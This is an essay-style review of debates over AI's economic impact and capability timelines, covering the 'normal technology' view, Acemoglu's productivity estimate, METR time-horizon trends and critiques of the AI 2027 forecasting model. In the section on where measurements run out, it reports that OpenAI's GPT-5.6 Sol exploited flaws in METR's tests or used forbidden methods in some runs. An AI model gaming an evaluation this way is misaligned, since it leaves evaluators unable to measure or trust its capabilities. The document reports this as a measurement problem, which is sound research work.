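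The precedent explains why a much better technology can raise output very little at first, but it is weaker evidence about how long the delay will be this time. Factory owners had to pay for new machinery and often new buildings, whereas an insurance company can change how it handles claims without rebuilding its offices. However, laws and professional habits may change no faster than they did a century ago.

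### Capability and reliability

Narayanan suspects that people who try AI at work and give up know something its developers don't, though slow adoption could also reflect timid managers. The reason these users cite most often is unreliability. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a test. It may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, so a company can safely hand those tasks over. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so someone has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined distinguished between these cases, and METR's 50% time horizon doesn't either.

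In *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan proposed measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Their measures cover whether an agent gives consistent results, handles small changes in its surroundings, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair. Across models released by three leading companies over about 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

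That is the best evidence for the slow-adoption view's claim that test scores improve faster than usefulness. However, a small gain in points can matter a lot near the top of a scale. An agent that goes from 85% to 95% reliable fails a third as often. Narayanan hopes that reliability will keep improving, and he describes the obstacle as one that current agents face. For now, he thinks an agent can have any two of these properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

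### Why they do not forecast intelligence

Forecasts of superintelligence assume that intelligence determines what AI can do in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor think this misunderstands human ability, which they say depends mostly on learning and tools and is seldom limited by biology. A visitor from the distant past would find people today superintelligent, though human brains have changed little. AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. They think the important comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

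Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people are already close to the limit of what is possible at many tasks. Nobody can forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, however intelligent they are, because tiny errors in the starting data grow too quickly. In their 2025 essay, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant teams with modern data and software, which makes evolution irrelevant. These two predictions are useful because tests can refute them, which is hard to do with a general claim about intelligence.

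Some limits on automation depend on what society allows rather than on AI's ability. For example, an AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless it is allowed to run experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that whether AI outperforms people at most jobs depends on the world as well as the system, and that no laboratory test can establish it.

Comparing AI with people who use AI depends on those people continuing to add something to what the AI can do alone. If an AI working alone did as well as one with a human partner, further improvements in AI would no longer make the partner more valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain useful in deciding what AI should do and in controlling it, and they try to explain why in much of their 2026 work.

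### How they defended and revised the view in 2026

Software engineering is a hard test for the view that AI will spread gradually, because programmers took up AI early and few regulations stand in the way. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a working product for which the engineer is accountable. They argue that AI speeds up only the coding, which Narayanan puts at perhaps a third of the work. If so, even instant coding would cut the total time by about a third and make an engineer about 1.5 times as productive.

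They argue that better capabilities alone will not be enough to automate the outer layers. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, they add that if this holds even in software, most other professions are probably even more protected. Accountability supports the argument well, because customers want somebody to answer for failures. But delivering software also includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code, and deciding what to build includes working out specifications. These look like cognitive tasks at which AI could improve, so the claim needs more support than the fact that AI has not taken them over yet.

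Their position on recursive self-improvement has changed more. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near achieving it, and acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody did. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling his audience to take it seriously. He called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example.

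He also argued that self-improvement would not necessarily bring everything people associate with it. An AI that tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work has in some sense built its successor, but Narayanan regards this as an elaborate version of the automatic tuning researchers have done for years. Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers would be a far greater achievement. He expects AI to improve fastest where it can verify success, as with speed and efficiency, and sees creativity as the clearest example of something it cannot verify. He described his claims about AI's creative limits as hypotheses that still need testing.

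Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument about adoption to jobs and output, but not to every danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he accepts their account of the labour market but is more pessimistic than they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, and they base their case about misuse on society's ability to build defences.

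### Acemoglu's calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for economic growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu does, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. He forecasts how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. His method relies on Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving:

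$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share exposed} \times \text{share profitable} \times \text{cost saving}$$

| Factor | Acemoglu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | A classification of which tasks language models could speed up |
| Share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | A study that compared the cost of computer-vision systems with wages |
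| Average saving in the total cost of each task | 14.4% | Experiments that imply a 27% saving in labour, which makes up just over half of the cost |

Multiplying the two shares gives 4.6% of all tasks, and a 14.4% saving on those tasks raises productivity by 0.66% over the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu suspects that this is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. His estimate falls to about 0.53% when he allows for harder ones.

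A critic who expects ten times as much has to reach 6.6%, and cannot do so by changing any one factor.

| Change to Acemoglu's figures | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI does the labour in the automated tasks for nothing | 2.4% |
| Firms can profitably automate every exposed task | 2.9% |
| Every task in the economy is exposed | 3.3% |
| Half of all tasks are exposed, firms automate 60% of them, and labour savings are 41% | 6.6% |

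If the cost saving stays the same, firms must find AI worth using for 46% of all work instead of 4.6%. So the dispute is mainly over how much work AI can do profitably within the decade. Acemoglu's figures are open to challenge, since the 23% comes from image-recognition systems and the experiments predate AI agents. Anyone who expects AI to match top experts at every cognitive task will also reject the 19.9%. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the gains grow.

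Other economists have used the same formula with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) classes 42% of current jobs as exposed, meaning that generative AI could automate at least half of their activities. It projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035, a little over twice Acemoglu's estimate. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel interpreted the evidence more optimistically in 2024 and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 points, so respectable readings of the same literature can differ by a factor of more than 15.

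Another objection is that the formula leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* complains that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but dismisses this one in a sentence. It suggests that letting more fields make advances through computation could by itself double productivity growth. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, doubling that rate would add about 10% over a decade, some 15 times Acemoglu's gain. The critique offers little support for this possibility, but it is right that the omission matters. Acemoglu's calculation counts only the gains from doing existing tasks more cheaply, so it is not evidence against a forecast in which AI mainly produces new technology.

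### What if AI does the adopting?

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around itself, a sufficiently capable AI could study a company's procedures, write the missing software and train the staff. It might even learn a job as a new employee does, without any redesign. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, the first being that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

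Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so improving the system cannot remove them. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients, no matter how quickly someone thinks of it. Narayanan also thinks it would be a dystopia if AI owned companies and hired and fired people, and that governments should prevent this even if the AI does exactly what its designers intended.

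This argument is convincing where trials or laws limit how quickly AI can be adopted. Much office work faces neither constraint, so the delay there must come from AI's own shortcomings or from the habits of existing firms. A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start, and if AI became reliable, competition from such firms could shorten the adaptation stage considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that change will take decades therefore depends more on AI's limitations than their emphasis on institutions suggests.

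### What if AI companies need no outside adopters?

The feedback loop in the case for rapid automation can run inside one company, so it avoids most of the delays in adoption. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by the newsletter Second Thoughts, traces much of the dispute to this point. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence is developed in a laboratory in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated exchanges between research and real-world use.

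Proponents of the slow-adoption view argue that a laboratory cannot supply everything an AI needs to learn. Doctors and lawyers rely on tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, and companies discover many failures only when customers encounter them. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI which has mastered AI research could immediately practise medicine. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will master AI research, because an AI company already employs the experts, owns the data on their work and can reorganise that work as it likes. Adoption could therefore be slow in hospitals even if AI research is automated quickly.

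### What if past technologies are a poor guide?

METR's time horizon has doubled every several months, and no earlier general-purpose technology improved nearly as fast while people were still learning to use it. Fast improvement could shorten adaptation, since a more capable agent needs fewer special procedures, or lengthen it, if managers put off redesigning their work around a tool that will soon be obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a lack of capability was not what held adoption back.

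The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's points about benchmarks, reliability and institutions, but objects that they use these points to play down AI's impact. Evidence that a change will be slow doesn't show that it will resemble earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say nobody can usefully foresee what will follow the world they describe, just as people at the start of the industrial revolution could not have predicted computers.

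If neither breakthroughs nor disappointments count as evidence, what would? A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That is a better test than a benchmark score because it requires a finished product that works in everyday life.

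### What both camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. That November, the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Kapoor and Narayanan and by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had brought them together and written the first draft.

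Their agreement depends on what they call *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, because people will move to other tasks when AI automates one, and the remaining tasks will slow the whole process, including AI research. They agree that the result will not be normal if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, because it would also be better than people at the tasks they moved to.

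Each side qualifies this. *AI 2027* holds that AI could stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches top humans at most jobs well before it matches them at all jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI, because they think it requires feedback from the world. They believe their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived gradually through such feedback.

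They also agreed on several expectations for the rest of the decade:

- AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would reveal little about jobs, and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors consider some of the benchmarks important evidence about the automation of AI research.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. It could succeed on average and still fail in ways that no travel agent would.
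- Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and early that year people would still do most work. The *AI 2027* authors only just agreed, with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

The agreement on dates ended within a year, when Kokotajlo and Lifland came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The conditional part of the agreement does not depend on those dates. Narayanan and Kapoor have committed to the view that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed by about 2035.

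## The case for extending measured trends, and the dispute over the curve

Whether strong AGI arrives by 2035 depends partly on how fast AI's capabilities keep growing. People who hold the measured-trend view extend the growth already observed, without having to assume that AI will speed up its own development or that institutions will hold it back. Their forecasts can still shift by years depending on which measurements they use, what kind of curve they fit and how far they extend it.

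### How the starting year changes the forecast

METR's first study, published in March 2025, found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The following January, METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170 and calculated the doubling time over three periods. The table below projects each doubling time forward from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its horizon was about 12 hours, according to a summary of METR's work, *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A working year of 2,000 hours is 167 times as long, or 7.4 doublings.

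| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon of a working month (167 hours) | Horizon of a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The projected dates for a horizon of one working year are more than two years apart, although they all come from METR's measurements. They also assume a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, so at the middle pace a model would reach 80% success on the same tasks nine to eleven months later.

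The longest period covers the most progress, but its earliest models could complete only tasks that take people a few seconds. METR reused its old estimates for those models rather than testing them on the new tasks. The shortest period best reflects how companies build AI now, but it contains few models, so one unusual model can tilt the trend line. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024.

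Results from recent models support the faster rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in early 2025. Doubling every seven months would have put the leading model at a little over three hours a year later, but Opus 4.6 reached 12. METR also found that Anthropic's own capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If time horizons still track such indices as they have in the past, a speed-up of that size would roughly halve the doubling time of horizons.

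The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. It fell to 131 on the new ones because METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new set is better, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and says the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty.

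Errors in the human times have had less effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could make all of them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the middle pace, an error of that size would move every date in the table by about five months.

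A steady doubling of the horizon doesn't guarantee that capability is growing steadily. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius does for temperature, and he thinks no such scale exists. In METR's data, for example, Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes in 2023. The leading models' horizons rose through most of this range between then and early 2025, so they could grow quickly with little real improvement.

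Growth did not slow once horizons passed 30 minutes, although it should have if that were the whole explanation. In the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons grew from one hour to 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every 97 days.

All these figures describe tasks that resemble software engineering and research. On its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or more. At the middle pace, a field with a horizon ten times shorter is 14 months behind, and one with a horizon a hundred times shorter is almost two and a half years behind.

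### A trend in ordinary work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group, is the broadest test outside software. The researchers started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation, and used GPT-4 to pick out tasks on which a language model could save at least a tenth of a worker's time. They collected 12,078 written examples covering 6,648 of these tasks, and five of their 41 models attempted each example.

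People with experience in the relevant job scored every response from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A 7 means the manager could use the response without edits, though it is only just good enough. An 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. Across all models and tasks, 60% of responses scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Legal tasks had the lowest success rate, at just under 50%.

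Mertens and colleagues found that success depended much less on a task's length than in METR's tests. Making a task ten times as long lowered a 60% success rate to about 53%. On METR's tasks, the same change would lower it to between 13% and 20%, judging by how much shorter 80% horizons are than 50% horizons. They compare a steep curve like METR's to a crashing wave, because AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. They compare their own flat curve to a rising tide, because AI improves a little at everything.

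Forecasting when AI will master a particular job requires the slope of the curve as well as the doubling time. Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task a model could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than any of METR's three figures. Yet success on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, because a task twice as long was hardly any harder. If AI succeeds at half of some group of tasks today, their figures imply that it would succeed at about 59% of them a year from now. A METR-style curve with a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 131 days implies 84%.

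Some of the flatness may come from how the study measured time and quality. The workers estimated how long each task takes and judged quality by opinion, and random errors in either would make the fitted curve flatter than the true one. METR instead timed most of its tasks and scored them automatically.

The study forecasts that by 2030 AI will produce a usable response to 88–97% of these tasks, a response at least as good as an average worker's to 85–96%, and one better than an average worker's to 78–91%. A simple calculation gives a figure within the first range. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Starting from about 30% in 2025, two more halvings in five years would bring it to about 7.5%, which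 is a success rate of about 92.5%.

Mertens and colleagues assume that progress will not slow, so they treat these figures as an upper bound. They are right to be cautious, because they estimated the trend over five quarters and extended it for more than four years. That is well beyond the AI Futures Project's rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Even at a success rate of 88%, about one response in eight would be unusable, so somebody would still have to check them all.

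Even so, this is a forecast of rapid change. It differs from *AI 2027* mainly in being gradual. Improvement would be spread over several years and across most kinds of office work, so governments and workers would have time to see it coming.

### What a steepening curve assumes

METR and MIT FutureTech both assume that progress will continue at its past pace. METR says on its web page that it fits an exponential to time horizons because an exponential matched the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a definite date.

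The original timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave a probability of about 45% to a curve of the second kind. In that curve, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time *T*, then the time needed for all the doublings that will ever happen is

$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.81\,T + \dots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.9} = 10\,T$$

With a first doubling of 131 days, the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, or about 3.6 years. The date depends on only two numbers, the length of the first doubling, which METR measures, and the percentage by which each later doubling shrinks, which is an assumption. The table shows how much the date changes with that percentage when the curve starts from 12 hours in February 2026.

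| Each doubling takes | Horizon of a working year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | September 2028 | Never |
| 5% less time | May 2028 | April 2033 |
| 10% less time | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 15% less time | October 2027 | June 2028 |

The assumption moves the forecast date by less than a year for AI that can do tasks lasting a working year. It matters far more in forecasts of AI that can do tasks of any length.

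### titotal's critique and the forecasters' reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, criticized the original model on these grounds. The model's curve began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling took four and a half months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months. The forecasters gave most of their settings a range of possible values, but they fixed the 10% without explaining why they chose it.

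The starting horizon had no effect on the date when the projected horizon became infinite. A model limited to tasks lasting a nanosecond would reach that point on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks. A Reddit user tested this by running the published simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder was 2035, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

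The forecasters replied in late 2025 that nobody should change the starting horizon alone, because they think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. If doublings get faster as horizons grow, an AI with a far shorter horizon must be on a much slower part of the curve. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. Applying the 10% rule backwards over those doublings makes the first one take about 16 years and puts an infinite horizon more than 160 years away.

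This reply answers the nanosecond example but not the larger objection. The forecasters still had to choose how quickly the doubling time shrinks, and the date when the curve reaches infinity still depended on that choice.

titotal's second test was a backcast. A forecasting model that describes how AI progress works should also give sensible results for the past. The original model assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast as people could make it alone, and that this figure would rise as AI improved. Run backwards, it gave a figure of about 0.6 for 2022. That would mean AI had been slowing research down, and one of the forecasters had himself estimated a small speed-up for that period.

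The cause was a mistake in the code. Lifland had meant the extra speed, the multiplier minus 1, to grow by equal factors, so that it could never fall below zero. The code made the whole multiplier grow by equal factors instead. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrived, the two rules give different values halfway:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06 \qquad\qquad 1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$$

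The published model therefore had AI speeding up research too much, too early. Correcting this mistake delayed the median arrival of a superhuman coder by nine months. The forecasters made corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, these moved Lifland's median in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

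After the correction, the steepening curve matched past time horizons much better. The forecasters admitted that this was partly luck, because they had not run a backcast before publishing. They conceded that a widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* trend did not come from the model, and later found an error in the code that drew it. They said, however, that the model's own curve would have made the AI systems released that spring look like stronger evidence for fast progress.

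### Why past data cannot settle the shape

Even a model that matched past data perfectly would not settle what happens next. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable settings, to the 11 time horizons then available. Both fitted about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

METR's newer figures raise the same difficulty. The table compares two curves that start at Opus 4.6 and extend back in time. One has a constant doubling time of 131 days. On the other, the doubling time is 89 days in February 2026, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

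| Horizon | First model to reach it | Constant pace | Steepening pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | February 2026 (Opus 4.6) | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| 3.5 minutes | March 2023 (GPT-4) | May 2023 | January 2023 |
| 2 seconds | February 2019 (GPT-2) | December 2020 | June 2017 |

Both curves date GPT-4 to within about two months and miss GPT-2 by similar amounts in opposite directions, so preferring one requires a reason other than fit. By July 2028, the constant-pace curve reaches a horizon of about eight months of work, while the steepening curve reaches an infinite one.

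titotal concludes that with so few data points forecasters should keep to the simple exponential, as METR does, and should not add settings that nobody can check. The forecasters reply, much as they do in defence of their later model, that leaving out things they expect to matter, such as AI's contribution to research, would only hide their guesses. Both points are reasonable, and they lead to different uses. The exponential is a better record of what has happened. The more complicated model is more useful for working out what follows from a particular belief about research.

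### Reasons to expect shorter doublings

The forecasters decided that 45% had been too low a probability for the steepening curve, and gave two main reasons.

Their first argument is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches.

The forecasters had raised a problem with this argument in their original write-up. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. If AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, as people's does, it may eventually drop below 50% or 80%, which would make the horizon finite however good the AI is. titotal noted that the forecasters were therefore unwilling to endorse their only argument for a curve that reaches infinity. titotal also rejected the idea of an infinite horizon because, taken literally, it means a task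 that would take a person infinite time.

Lifland later addressed the problem of falling success rates with a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times as fast as normal. They could make 100 attempts at a task in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or 87%. Their 80% horizon would be infinite if the chance per attempt stayed at or above about 2% for tasks of any length. The argument works only if the programmers can recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy when a program passes its tests but hard when the task is to run a research project well.

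The second argument is about the skills people need for long projects, such as planning, dividing the work into parts, noticing mistakes and changing course. Lifland thinks these skills carry over from one long project to another much better than the specialised knowledge that decides success on short tasks. If so, an AI would need less extra ability to go from month-long projects to two-month ones than to go from one-minute tasks to two-minute ones.

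titotal finds the opposite at least as plausible. An amateur can often complete a week's project by following tutorials and copying code, while a year's project needs somebody with years of experience. AI systems also learn from examples, and examples of year-long projects are scarce.

If longer tasks took progressively less extra ability, as Lifland describes, their difficulty for AI would level off as human time increased. Nguyen and Fithian found an almost straight relationship above 30 minutes, so there is no sign of this effect yet. But Lifland expects it to become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, where METR's tests had almost no tasks. His own estimates of the difficulty of each doubling suggested that the 10% rule was too aggressive at short horizons. For the later AI Futures Model, he and his colleagues settled on a median reduction of 8% per doubling, which they describe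 as highly uncertain.

Both sides agree that the fast growth since 2024 is weak evidence for a steepening curve. The growth could be the start of one, a switch to a faster but constant pace, or a temporary burst.

### Reasons to expect longer doublings

The case for a temporary burst depends on how companies have trained recent models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies greatly expanded it in 2024 and 2025, especially for coding and other long tasks. Kwa and colleagues warned in their 2025 study that this expansion might bring a one-time boost, with growth slowing once the easiest gains had been made.

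*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 estimates, predicts that growth in horizons will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable fraction of spending on compute. Horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

To see why the fraction matters, suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year and the company uses 1% of it for reinforcement learning. It can increase that part tenfold a year by taking compute from other uses.

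| Year | Total compute | Reinforcement learning | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 100 | 6% |
| 3 | 6,400 | 1,000 | 16% |
| 4 | 25,600 | 10,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 102,400 | 100,000 | 98% |

After the fifth year there is no compute left to reallocate, so the compute spent on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. If the horizon grew in proportion to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, the horizon's growth would fall from tenfold to fourfold a year. If a shortage of chips, power or money then cut the growth of total compute to twofold a year, the horizon would double only once a year. At that rate, the 7.4 doublings from 12 hours to a working year would take more than seven years, compared with about two and a half years at the middle pace.

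Mertens and colleagues also list limits to compute and slower improvements in hardware and algorithms as reasons to expect slower progress. These are ordinary limits on an industry that has been growing very fast, and they could slow progress even if AI faces no fundamental barrier.

By November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in the measurements. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or training data that would stop progress over the following 12 months, according to Infobae. They had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed their minds several times during the visit. It also covered only one company, and the post's forecast runs until the end of 2027.

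The absence of a slowdown is little evidence of when one will come, because growth that eventually levels off along an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. METR rejects such a curve for time horizons partly because it has seen no slowing, and partly because small changes in the early data would give very different estimates of where growth ends. titotal raised the same problem with the *AI 2027* forecasters, who fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on a test of AI research engineering. They had to guess the curve's upper limit because they could not estimate it from the data.

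### Where the measurements run out

More data on the best models would help distinguish these curves, but METR's January set of tasks is too easy to provide much. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR measured human times for just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit at 12 hours.

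The following month, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the model exploited flaws in the test or used methods that the task did not allow. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted those runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
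| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest, so a decision about scoring made as much difference as 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A forecaster could cite the first reading as evidence of a slowdown since Opus 4.6, or the third as evidence of explosive growth.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to assess a single model, but because the judgement relies on the trend, it cannot be used as evidence that the trend has continued.

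METR has since added harder tests. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest evaluations of public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

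Longer tasks let METR measure longer horizons, but it is harder to measure how long they take humans. Few people will spend weeks on a test, and the lengths of the newly added tasks are estimates. If those estimates were all too high by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would be unaffected. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler points to a possible source of such an error, which outsiders cannot yet check. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. AI's horizon would then appear to grow more slowly than it really does.

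## Whether success on test tasks carries over to real work

METR's longer tasks are still test tasks, so a forecast about jobs or AI research also needs evidence that AI does about as well at real work. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own researchers. The agents fail far more often than their benchmark results would suggest. If that gap stays the same size, what the benchmark-based forecasts predict would only happen later, but a growing gap would undermine the forecasts.

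### What test tasks leave out

*The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 critique by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes one of METR's longer tasks, which took experts almost 24 hours on average. The AI has to write code that processes payments and avoids duplicates when transactions arrive from different time zones in different currencies. The 3,000-word instructions set out the rules for matching two payments. In a company, an engineer would usually have to work out those rules by asking colleagues and studying the existing system, which is much of the difficulty of the job.

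METR also needs tasks that can be scored automatically, which excludes work whose quality becomes clear only months later, such as choosing a research direction. While the AI works on a test task, nobody else changes the code and no customer changes the requirements.

Benchmarks for other office work have similar limits. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three of them for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession.

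Training may widen the difference between performance on tests and performance in real work. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. Companies therefore improve their models most on the kinds of tasks used in benchmarks. According to Infobae, METR warns that Anthropic's capabilities index may overstate real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks.

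### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gave the first detailed figures from inside an AI company. OpenAI took tasks that its researchers had given to coding agents and grouped them by how long each would probably take a person. An AI classifier then judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those made up 30% of all tasks, a reported success rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 32% to 62%.

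In November, OpenAI published an update, also under the title *Research acceleration* (2026). Success had risen quickly since the spring.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

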